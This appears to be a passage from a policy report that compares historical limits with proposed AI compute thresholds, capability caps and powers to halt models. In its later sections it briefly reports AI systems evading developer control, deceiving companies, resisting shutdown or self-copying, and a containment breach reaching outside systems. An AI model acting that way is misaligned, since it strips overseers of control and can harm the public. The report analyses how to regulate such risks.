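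The Dutch parliament recently chose not to extend the 14-day limit on embryo research, but it expanded what scientists can do within that limit. The country's Health Council had recommended doubling the limit, according to Planer's *Scientists call for review of 14 day embryo research rule*. On 10 November 2026 the Senate voted by 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos specifically for research, not just use those left over from fertility treatment. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that scientists may keep the new embryos for no more than 14 days. Even so, Darroch's *Senators back plan to cultivate embryos for scientific research* (2026) reports that one opponent warned against opening the door to a "sliding scale". The majority was only three votes, so supporters might well have lost if they had also proposed 28 days.

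Scientists can also study early development without using embryos, by growing stem cells into models that resemble embryos closely enough to answer some of the same questions. Deech told the Lords that these models might come close to being real embryos, and she wanted a separate way to regulate them. A voluntary code currently covers them in Britain. If the models keep improving, the 14-day rule could stay the same while affecting less and less of the research it was meant to restrict.

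### Which limits held and which moved

The cases differ in what people could increase without breaking the limit and in who could change it.

| Limit | First bound someone | What people could still increase | How it could change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruiser size, 1922 | About 1924 | The number of cruisers | By treaty, or a party could leave | Navies built up to it, and two exceeded it |
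| Missiles with multiple warheads, 1974 and 1979 | 1985 | Warheads | By treaty, or a party could walk away | The United States exceeded it in 1986 |
| Nuclear test yield, 1974 | 1976 | The number of smaller tests | By treaty, or a party could leave | The largest tests stopped |
| Seabed weapons, 1971 | Never | Missiles on submarines | By treaty, or a party could leave | No known deployments |
| Embryo research, 1979 and 1984 | 2016 | Research before day 14, and work on embryo models | By legislation; the professional guideline, by its own society | The law held in Britain and the Netherlands; the guideline moved in 2021 |

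The margin between a limit and existing weapons or research does not explain whether the limit held. The 14-day rule had a margin of decades and the test ban had none, yet both held. The limit on cruisers had a small margin and came under pressure within about two years.

Limits lasted longer when crossing them brought no urgent advantage over a rival. A laboratory that stops an embryo experiment on day 13 may lose a discovery, but a foreign laboratory that continues does not endanger it. A navy with 7,000-ton cruisers, however, had good reason to fear one with 10,000-ton cruisers. The nuclear test ban is a partial exception. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals, but the ban applied to both equally and left them free to test most of the weapons they wanted. AI developers are in a position closer to that of the navies, and Anthropic has cited competition as a reason not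 to pause alone.

Limits also worked better when they measured what people were worried about. A limit on days of development directly restricts how far an embryo develops, at least until embryo models become good substitutes. The number of launchers became a poor measure of destructive power once each missile could carry ten warheads, and training compute has similarly become a weaker measure of capability, so either could stay within a limit while the danger grew.

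A limit was more likely to last if only a legislature could change it. The stem-cell society revised its guideline five years after the first experiments approached day 14, while the British Parliament has not changed the law in the ten years since those experiments. American officials could change the thresholds for computer exports by regulation, and did so repeatedly. But a limit that is hard to change is not necessarily a good one. Britain's law has lasted partly because Parliament rarely takes up embryo research, and Parliament would have been just as slow to lower the limit if scientists had discovered that 14 days was too long.

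## What do export controls, tariffs and emissions caps show about limits with room to spare?

There is little data on what people would have done without the limits on weapons and embryos. Governments keep better records of trade and pollution, so the effects of limits on them are easier to measure, even when the limits were well above what anyone was doing.

### Computer exports

The United States has long required a licence to export its fastest computers to some countries, because these machines can help design nuclear weapons, aircraft and submarines. In 1992 the threshold was 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of speed like FLOP/s, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006).

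American companies always made some computers faster than this threshold. Officials tried to keep it above the speed of machines anyone could buy, but those machines improved quickly. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed that defined a supercomputer 12 years earlier.

From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan could buy freely, while Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. The threshold mattered most for the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. The first two rows of the table give the general definition of a supercomputer, and the other rows give the speed above which a civilian buyer in the third tier needed a licence.

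| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) | Multiple of the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

The threshold stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, then rose 27-fold over the next two and a half years. Military buyers had a lower threshold until 2000.

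### Who could raise the threshold

The president could set a new level, but in November 1997 Congress made the process slower. PolicyRisk's *Export Approvals for High Performance Computers* reproduces the law, which required a company to notify the Commerce Department before it sold a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If any of five senior officials objected in writing within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The president could raise the 2,000 figure only after sending Congress a report on whether other countries already sold such computers, every military use they could have, and how those uses would affect national security.

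Congress did not have to approve the report, but a new level could take effect only after a waiting period. This was about 180 days when President Bill Clinton raised the level in 1999 (Federal Register, 1999) and 60 days by January 2001. Even 60 days was long for this industry. Commerce Department notices collected in *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006) show that a notification level of 28,000 MTOPS took effect on 26 February 2001, about six months after Clinton's report, and that a level of 85,000 replaced it 22 days later.

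Sales above the threshold also grew faster than officials had expected. In 1997 a Commerce official told Congress that companies were exporting about two computers a week that would require notice, according to the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*. In fiscal year 1998 they exported 390, more than seven a week. The law also required officials to check where each computer had gone. Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), found in *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* that officials had completed 104 of those 390 checks, all with satisfactory results.

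### What the auditors found

Officials expected an eight-processor computer with a speed of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so they set the threshold 8 per cent above that, at 28,000 MTOPS.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because a buyer could link many permitted computers into a cluster. People had already built clusters from ordinary parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. GAO also considered the measure outdated because it depended mainly on a processor's clock rate and ignored how fast a computer could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. Clinton's report did not meet the law's requirements, since it covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses for computers up to the new threshold.

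Two years later, the auditors found that President George W. Bush had raised the threshold too early. He had justified the increase to 190,000 by predicting that 32-processor servers of about that speed would be widely available in early 2002. The auditors contacted all ten manufacturers named in his report and found that only Unisys was making one, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The revision had begun with a letter from a computer industry coalition, and the Commerce Department had not commissioned a study of foreign suppliers because, officials said, industry had made its case informally.

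The State Department replied that clusters had made fast computers impossible to control anyway. But a Defense Department analysis had concluded in October 2001 that a cluster was less capable than a single fast machine. If that was right, the higher threshold gave foreign militaries access to computing capability they could not easily build themselves.

### A new measure and a higher threshold

In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", measured in weighted teraflops (WT). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old measure treated clusters of cheap processors much like specialised supercomputers. The new measure counts only high-precision arithmetic. It multiplies the speed of vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, by 0.9 and the speed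 of non-vector processors by 0.3. The threshold of 0.75 WT therefore allowed 2.5 trillion operations per second on non-vector processors, but only 0.83 trillion on vector processors.

This was a better measure of what officials cared about, but the change also relaxed the controls. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had attached extensive conditions to its licences for 29 computers. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) found that 28 of them would need no licence under the new threshold. GAO could not work out why officials had chosen 0.75 over other values. The Defense Department replied that technology changed too fast for anyone to list every military use.

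The same law still applied in 2023, when the threshold rose from 29 to 70 WT. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains that 32-processor servers were approaching the old threshold and that the new one left room for "a few years' growth". The bureau expected no change in the number of licence applications.

Export controls on computers are the closest precedent for an AI compute threshold, because both use computation as a proxy for danger. Clusters of smaller computers weakened the export threshold, much as distillation and better algorithms weaken a training threshold. There may be less pressure to raise the AI threshold, though. A company that needed an export licence could lose a sale to a foreign competitor, whereas under the American state laws a developer above 10^26 FLOP mostly has to publish documents and report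 incidents.

The 1997 law also required the president to answer sensible questions about each new threshold, but it specified no consequence for failing to do so. GAO found the answers inadequate in 2000, 2002 and 2006, and the thresholds took effect anyway. Article 51 of the EU AI Act and California's yearly review also call for updates, but neither guarantees that anyone will show how a new threshold relates to danger.

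American export controls have sometimes become stricter. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted AI chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia designed versions for China with slower connections to stay below the limit. A year later the department responded by dropping the connection test, so those chips needed a licence too.

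### How a tariff ceiling can matter without being reached

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise not to charge more than a stated maximum tariff on each product. The WTO calls these maximums "bindings", but many are far above the tariffs that governments charge, so they are not binding in the sense used elsewhere in this report. India's maximum tariffs on farm products, for example, average more than 100 per cent, roughly three times the average it charges. A government that wants to exceed a maximum is supposed to compensate the countries whose exports would suffer, and if it does not, they may retaliate.

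A ceiling can affect trade without changing any tariff because exporters have to spend money before they know what future tariffs will be. Suppose a country charges 5 per cent, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it will soon try to raise the tariff to 50 per cent. The expected tariff is

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 14 per cent.

With a ceiling of 15 per cent, it is

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 per cent.

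A hypothetical company must spend $115,000 on product approvals and a local distributor to enter this market, and it cannot recover the money. Before that cost, it would earn $150,000 if the tariff stays at 5 per cent, $110,000 at 15 per cent and nothing at 50 per cent. It could also wait for the government's decision, but it would then miss contracts worth $15,000.

| Expected profit | No ceiling | Ceiling of 15 per cent |
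|---|---|---|
| Enter now | $5,000 | $27,000 |
| Wait, and enter only if the tariff stays at 5 per cent | $16,000 | $16,000 |

The current tariff is 5 per cent with or without the ceiling, but the company enters now only if there is one. Otherwise it does better to wait, even though entering now would be profitable on average.

The result also depends on whether the company believes the ceiling will hold. If it thinks a government that wanted 50 per cent would ignore the ceiling half the time, its expected profit from entering now falls to $16,000, the same as from waiting.

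### Evidence on tariff ceilings

In *Commercial Policy Variability, Bindings, and Market Access* (2004), Joseph Francois and Will Martin developed a method for estimating the value of such a ceiling. The economic loss from a tariff grows roughly with the square of the tariff, so rare high tariffs cause a disproportionate share of the loss. In the example above, the ceiling halves the expected tariff but cuts the expected square by seven-eighths, from 520 to 65. Francois and Martin applied their method to farm trade, where protection had varied widely from year to year, and found that a ceiling well above the average level could still greatly reduce the expected cost of protection. They calculated this from past variation in protection and did not test whether exporters responded.

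Kyle Handley (2014) tested whether the gap between a tariff and its WTO ceiling deters exporters in *Exporting under Trade Policy Uncertainty*, using detailed data on Australian imports. Australia's ceilings were much higher than its tariffs for some products and close to them for others. After accounting for the tariff itself, Handley found that fewer countries began exporting a product to Australia when its tariff had more room to rise, and that exporters of those products responded less to tariff cuts. He estimated that growth in the number of combinations of exporting country and product between 1993 and 2001 would have been 7 per cent lower without the ceilings. He also estimated that if Australia had cut both its tariffs and its ceilings to zero, more than half of the resulting growth would have come from removing the uncertainty.

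Governments may leave the most room on products they are most inclined to protect, and exporters might avoid those markets for other reasons. A later study avoids some of this problem. Until China joined the WTO in 2001, the United States charged low tariffs on Chinese goods but decided each year whether to renew them, and a refusal would have raised the average from about 4 per cent to over 30. Membership removed that threat but barely changed the tariffs. *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (Handley and Limão, 2017) attributes more than a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States from 2000 to 2005 to the removal of the threat.

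These studies are good evidence that a limit can change behaviour well before anyone reaches it. But the effect requires a bad outcome that people consider possible, a limit that would prevent it, and someone with a costly decision to make in the meantime. An AI reporting trigger does not prevent a bad outcome, though a company's promise to halt at a dangerous capability might. Governments or software makers could in principle base their plans on such a promise, but no one has measured whether they do.

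AI companies have a harder time making their limits credible than WTO members usually have. A country that breaks its tariff ceiling can expect retaliation from its trading partners, but Anthropic faced no comparable penalty when it dropped its pledge to pause. Even WTO ceilings depend on governments continuing to respect them, and in 2025 the United States charged many trading partners tariffs far above its own ceilings.

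For AI developers, the closest parallel is a threshold that protects them from regulation. A startup planning a training run of 10^24 FLOP can invest more confidently if it knows that the heaviest duties begin at 10^25. The EU offers only part of this assurance because the European Commission can also designate smaller models as subject to those duties.

### Europe's first emissions cap

The European Union's emissions trading system began in 2005. Each year, power stations and factories must hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The cap is the total number of allowances, which companies can trade. If the cap is lower than emissions would otherwise be, allowances become scarce and their price gives companies a reason to emit less.

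National governments set the caps for the first phase of the EU Emissions Trading System, from 2005 to 2007, before they had verified emissions data for most sites. They relied heavily on estimates from companies, which received most of their allowances free and so had a reason to estimate high. For 2005, governments issued almost 2.1 billion allowances, a surplus of about 4 per cent over verified emissions of about 2.0 billion tonnes.

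Nobody knew that the EU's first emissions cap was above actual emissions until April and May 2006, when governments published the first verified figures. The price of an allowance had been about €30. It fell by more than half within weeks, and to a few cents by the end of 2007. Companies could not save first-phase allowances for later years, so any surplus would become worthless when the phase ended. Allowances for 2008, when the cap would be tighter, still cost more than €20.

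A cap that turned out to be too high had therefore supported a substantial price for over a year. A company that ran short at the end of 2007 would have paid a fine of €40 a tonne and still had to hand over a 2008 allowance worth about €20. An allowance that avoided this was worth €60 if there was an overall shortage and nothing if there was a surplus. If traders thought the chance of a shortage was one half, they would pay about

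0.5 × 60 = €30.

The price of allowances in the EU's emissions trading system collapsed once traders learned that a surplus was likely. Economists generally find that the system's first phase still cut emissions by a few per cent, compared with the level they would have expected from economic growth. Uncertainty about whether the cap would bind was enough to change some firms' decisions.

### How Europe tightened the cap

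From 2008 companies could save allowances for later years. Recession then cut emissions while companies bought cheap credits from projects abroad, and by 2013 the new surplus had reached about two billion allowances, more than a year's emissions. The price fell below €5 that year but stayed above zero because companies could still use the allowances in later, tighter years. But saving also meant that an overly generous cap in one period weakened the cap in the next.

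The EU responded with several reforms:

- In 2013 a single European cap replaced the national ones, and it fell by a fixed amount every year.
- Between 2014 and 2016 the EU held back 900 million allowances that it had planned to auction.
- Since 2019 a reserve has automatically withdrawn allowances from auctions when the surplus is too large. Since 2023 the EU has cancelled most of the allowances in it.
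- A 2023 law made the yearly reductions steeper, so that emissions in the covered sectors would be 62 per cent below their 2005 level by 2030.

The price of an EU emissions allowance briefly passed €100 in February 2023. The EU's cap was too high in 2005 but became one of its main tools for cutting emissions. Of these cases, it is the best evidence that a lax limit can become strict.

The main lesson for AI is that regulators need verified data to notice when a limit is too high. The EU discovered its mistake after one year because independent verifiers had checked emissions at each site. Outsiders still cannot verify how much compute a leading model used, so a regulator could set an AI threshold much too high and take years to find out. The evidence from allowance prices applies less well to AI, because a company needs allowances from its first tonne of emissions and can sell any it doesn't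 use, while a developer with a model at half the compute threshold owes nothing and has nothing to sell.

### Surplus allowances under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set national emissions limits for 2008 to 2012. Russia and Ukraine agreed to keep their average emissions at or below the 1990 level. Their industries had shrunk after the Soviet Union broke up, so Russia's emissions were about a third below the limit and Ukraine's were more than half below. Both countries could comply without cutting emissions, and they could sell the surplus, which critics called "hot air", to countries that were above their own limits.

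The generous limits probably helped to bring the treaty into force. After the United States withdrew, the remaining countries needed Russia to ratify it, and the prospect of selling allowances was one of the attractions for Russia. But each surplus allowance a buyer used let it emit another tonne without a new cut elsewhere.

Countries could also save their surplus for the next period. By 2012 analysts estimated the surplus at around 13 billion tonnes, almost three years of the EU's total emissions. At a conference in Doha that December, governments restricted its use, and the likely buyers, including the EU and Japan, promised not to buy it. Russia took on no new limit for the second period.

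None of the AI thresholds in force lets one developer sell its unused compute allowance to another, so this problem does not arise directly. It would matter if governments gave each country or company a tradable compute budget. Governments would then have to decide whether a country or company that had stopped training large models for commercial reasons should be able to sell its unused budget.

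### Why the limits moved in different directions

| Limit | What made it credible | What happened to unused room | How the limit changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer exports | Licences and penalties, though clusters offered a way around them | Buyers could combine permitted machines | Up almost a thousandfold from 1992 to 2002 |
| WTO tariff ceilings | Compensation or retaliation | Governments could raise tariffs later | Little since the 1990s |
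| EU emissions, first phase | A fine of €40 a tonne, plus the missing allowance | Companies could sell it but not save it beyond 2007 | Down |
| Kyoto limits | Weak penalties | Countries could sell or save it | Tighter for some countries, while others took no new limit |

Computer manufacturers knew which sales they were losing because of the export threshold, and they lobbied together to raise it. The people who might have been harmed by a higher threshold could not see the risk, because much of the information about military uses was secret. In Europe, governments had promised to cut emissions by set dates, and a cap that stayed too high would have made them miss those targets. Governments also auctioned a growing share of the allowances, so a tighter cap could bring in more money.

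AI thresholds face pressure in both directions, as the dispute between Anthropic and David Sacks over a federal threshold shows. No AI law yet includes a mechanism like the European reserve, which tightens the supply of emissions allowances under a published rule without a new vote. A comparable AI rule might lower the compute threshold whenever a model below it reached a specified dangerous capability. Regulators would then have to test some models below the threshold, and no law currently requires testing for most of those models.

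## What changes if crossing the threshold stops development instead of triggering a report?

If a developer underestimates how much compute a training run will use and crosses a reporting threshold, it has to file a late report with the government. If the threshold is a cap, the same mistake could force the developer to abandon the run. A run of 10^27 operations would cost about $1 billion on Clark's assumptions. Estimates of training compute can be off by 30 per cent, so a careful developer would plan to use only about three-quarters of what the cap allowed.

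Regulators' mistakes also have worse consequences. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026. If only one of them is dangerous, a reporting rule produces 23 unnecessary reports, while a cap stops 23 harmless models. Supporters of caps accept this because they doubt anyone could identify the dangerous model in time. Other proposals would leave training unrestricted but let an official or a judge halt a particular model.

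### Caps on compute

In *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed capping training compute at 10^27 FLOP for any model and running speed at 10^20 FLOP/s for any AI system.

The training cap was above every known model, but only a little over twice the compute used to train Grok-3, which was released a month earlier. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, it would close that gap in about six months. Leading models may have reached the cap by now, since Sacks claims they take around 10^27 FLOP to train.

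The speed cap limits how much work a finished model can do, which a training cap does not, but the limit is loose. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token, so a cap of 10^20 operations per second would in theory allow 50 million tokens a second. That is enough for a million copies, each writing 50 tokens a second. Chips rarely get near their peak speed when generating text, but even a tenth of that speed would be enough to run 100,000 copies at once.

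The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require governments to monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Further training of an existing model would have a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP, because developers could otherwise use it to get around the cap easily. GPT-4 used about 20 times the compute that the treaty would allow, and Grok-3 about 460 times. The treaty would therefore bind every leading developer from the first day.

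The two proposals also differ in how they deal with efficiency gains. If the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, developers limited to 10^24 FLOP could match GPT-4 in under three years and Grok-3 in five or six. The institute's draft would therefore also ban research into more efficient training methods. Without such a ban, Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP would have to drop by two-thirds every year to keep capability from rising, and few of the older limits on weapons and research were ever lowered.

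Enforcing the higher cap looks feasible. On Clark's assumptions, a run of 10^27 operations would occupy about 145,000 H100 chips for 100 days, and a site of that size is hard to hide. Aguirre would add controls built into the chips, so that a large cluster could not run without permission. The institute would instead have governments register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. That figure has some basis, because 16 such chips would need about two and a half years to perform 10^24 operations. But this rule would be harder to enforce, because 16 chips fit in two servers, and universities and small companies already own many such machines. The research ban would be harder still to enforce, because inspectors cannot easily tell what a researcher has worked out on paper.

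A cap can also apply to release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Department of Energy for testing. A developer that refused could not deploy its model. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the threshold as deliberately high, but Grok-3 had already passed it. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Congress would therefore have to vote to raise the threshold as ordinary commercial models reached it, or to lower it if smaller models became dangerous.

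### Caps on what a model can do

In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. They gave examples instead of a definitive list. Some were abilities that systems did not yet clearly have, such as copying themselves without human permission. Others were uses that were already possible, such as mass surveillance and impersonating people. A ban on those uses would already apply to current systems, and it would restrict users more than developers.

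A month later, a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Superintelligence is clearly above current systems, but the statement included no test for recognising it, which a developer would need well before finishing the model.

The most developed proposals concern AI that does AI research. They would attach very different consequences to much the same ability:

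- A bill from June 2026, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require a report when a model used only inside a company shows, unprompted, that it can materially speed up or automate AI development.
- The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants the government to specify thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. Past a threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.
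- California's November recommendations include a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California defines as a model designing its own successor without human input.

Fist, Khan and colleagues set out the institute's version in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They aren't sure that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks, particularly if governments do it badly, so they favour measures that would be cheap or useful even if automated research turned out to be harmless, and that would not put cautious companies at a disadvantage. Redirecting resources fits that approach because a false alarm would do less damage than it would under a ban. A company that moved a thousand researchers from making models stronger to making them safer would still have its staff, chips and products. However, much safety research also helps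 to build better models, so the government would have to decide which projects count.

California's definition has a different weakness. If "without human input" is the test, a company could stay below the threshold by having one employee approve each step, even if the employee understood little of it. The state's power may be broader than the definition. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reports that the state could restrict automated research whenever it involved catastrophic risks. That would cover the company with the token employee, but developers would find it much harder to tell where the limit is.

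Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay on pacing proposed slowing the whole frontier. Engadget's *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models* describes a three-step plan of "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators, coordination between companies, and cooperation between countries. A limit on pace does not prohibit any particular level of capability. Suppose effective compute now grows fifteenfold a year and an agreement held it to fourfold. A thousandfold increase would still happen, but it would take about five years instead of two and a half.

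Anthropic has not turned this into a rule. According to thezvi, Cimino said in October that the company was still working out "if or how" the ideas could become policy language. Companies also disagree about what to measure, and a limit is no use unless both sides accept how it is measured.

thezvi reports that eight states suing OpenAI want a court order against further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. The states also want to stop the company from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement until it can ensure that those models share human values. If a court agreed, OpenAI would face a capability cap that no legislature had voted on and that did not apply to its competitors.

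### Powers to halt a particular model

The federal government has already forced a company to withdraw models without relying on a threshold. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals used its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export-control law. Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Ten days before the suspension, Trump had signed an order stating that it authorised no mandatory licensing of new models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's actions since April amount to licensing anyway.

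Three proposals would give government a more formal power to halt models. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act, which became public in October, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce order the suspension. California's recommendations would give state officials a similar power. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that these officials would need compelling evidence and have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger.

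| | AEGIS draft | FRONTIER Act | California's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage | The same amounts of harm, if the risk is "present or impending" | Imminent catastrophic threat, or a serious risk of losing human control |
| Causes covered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, a model evading its developer's control | Those three, plus chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and serious crimes by unsupervised models | Catastrophic risks, including loss of control |
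| Who decides | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The Secretary of Commerce | State officials |
| When the halt starts | When the judge orders it | When the developer receives the order | Immediately |
| Role of the courts | Decide before the halt | Review the order after it becomes final | Review the order while it is in force, and may suspend it |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure:

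1. A licensed evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary may also act without a referral.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination of risk. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
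4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the halt, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable on a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the halt continues unless the court suspends it.

A developer could lose a model for about six weeks before any court considered whether the evidence justified the order, although it could bring a constitutional challenge sooner. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could mean ten years in prison.

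Instead of ordering a complete halt, the Secretary could restrict particular users or uses, or order a halt only if certain safeguards were missing. For example, when OpenAI declared that Astra had Critical cyber capability, an order could have required the limits on advanced cyber work that the company chose for itself.

Under AEGIS, a court would hear the evidence first, but this may be quick. Cimino says Anthropic wants a court to act quickly in an emergency, as courts already can when a workplace is urgently dangerous. thezvi notes that in workplace cases the government can get a temporary restraining order without notice. If AEGIS worked the same way, a judge might act within a day or two, and the two approaches would probably differ less in speed than in who has to be convinced. thezvi would still rather take the model down first and argue later than start in court, because mistakes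 with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. Cimino answers that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that protection, as would any company whose products a minister could withdraw for six weeks. Cimino also concedes that the bar cannot be so high that the government never uses the power.

All three proposals depend on someone noticing the danger. The FRONTIER Act requires continuous independent assessment only of developers that, over three years, earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. A newcomer with a leading model and no sales could receive an emergency order, but would have no licensed evaluator inside the company to recommend one. Companies would also choose and pay their evaluators under both federal proposals. CalMatters reports that a METR staff member told California senators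 that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. California's recommendations suggest that the state consider assigning the auditors itself.

A decision-maker can also fail to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the Secretary of Commerce could halt a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary chose not to, no other federal official could, including the president. California might still be able to order a shutdown, because the bill would override state rules on disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting but doesn't list shutdown orders.

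A shutdown order also depends on the developer's ability to carry it out. According to Al Bayan, California would require companies to work with cloud providers on procedures for stopping training, disabling agents and cutting off access. Independent testers would check regularly that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The state's report concedes that a model already running on outside servers would be hard to disable. An order would have little effect on a model whose weights had already been openly published.

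None of these proposals is law, and the FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress in January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers and global problems, expects Democrats to hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the next Congress, where overriding a veto would take 290 and 67 votes. It sees signs that shutdown powers might attract that many votes, but no such signs for rules strong enough to slow the leading companies. California's legislature does not face the obstacle of a veto, since Becerra supports a shutdown power.

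### Is the AEGIS threshold too high?

Critics object to how Anthropic's draft limits the size and type of harm that would allow the government to act. Mother Jones points out that the government could not act if a model seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that AI-powered fraud would not count. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

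Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June framework, on which the company based the bill, listed four catastrophic risks, including AI-accelerated AI development. Press accounts of the draft bill mention only the other three as grounds for a halt. A judge might still act if a self-improving model was about to escape control, but not simply because AI research had become fully automated. The omission is surprising because Amodei was calling for slower frontier AI development at the time.

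Cimino defends the threshold by saying that Anthropic took it directly from California law. That is accurate, and the number is not unusual. CSIS found that all current American bills define catastrophic risk as more than 50 to 100 deaths and over $1 billion in damage. Cimino also said it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds.

SB 53 uses its threshold to decide what developers must write about and report, and gives nobody the power to halt a model. Legislators' acceptance of a threshold for reporting does not show that it suits halting development. The threshold has worked badly for reporting, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The case for a high threshold is stronger when crossing it halts a model, because a mistaken order to halt does much more damage than a mistaken demand for a report.

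Some critics confuse the trigger for reporting with the trigger for stopping development. Cimino says the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, which closely describes the Hugging Face incident. Yet thezvi complains that such an incident would trigger nothing without 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and that it obviously should have been reported. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) correctly observes that no disclosed incident has caused harm on the scale of the threshold, but the draft does not require harm to have happened. To stop development, Commerce would have to convince a judge that such harm was foreseeable and imminent. After Hugging Face, it could have argued that the same models might attack a hospital network next, though it would have needed evidence that they were likely to.

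The FRONTIER Act separates reports from halts more clearly. A developer must report within 72 hours if it loses control of a model, if someone gains unauthorised access to the weights, or if a model deceives the company in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that none of these requires any harm to have happened. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion still apply to some reports, because they define catastrophic risk in the deception test and in a fourth category, actual harm from such a risk. An emergency order always requires an imminent risk of that size, but a developer must report a loss of control or a breach of the weights at any scale.

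### How sure does the government need to be?

A simple calculation shows why the two kinds of threshold should differ. Let C be the cost of a measure, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and e the share of that loss the measure would prevent. The measure is worth taking if the probability of catastrophe is above

p = C / (e × L).

The table applies this to three measures, with invented costs. The last cost is what a model earning $20 billion a year would lose in 45 days, about $2.5 billion.

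| Measure | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Worth it above this probability, if the loss is $1 billion | If the loss is $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File a report | $100,000 | One-tenth | 0.1 per cent | 0.001 per cent |
| Pause one internal project for 45 days | $50 million | All | 5 per cent | 0.05 per cent |
| Withdraw a widely used model for 45 days | $2.5 billion | All | Never | 2.5 per cent |

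On these figures, a threshold of $1 billion is far too high for reports and arguably too low for withdrawing a popular product. The critics of AEGIS are therefore right about small restrictions, such as pausing one unreleased model, because it makes little sense to wait for a billion-dollar danger before imposing them. A law could set a lower harm threshold for a narrow order than for a complete shutdown. Neither federal proposal does this, although the FRONTIER Act allows narrow orders.

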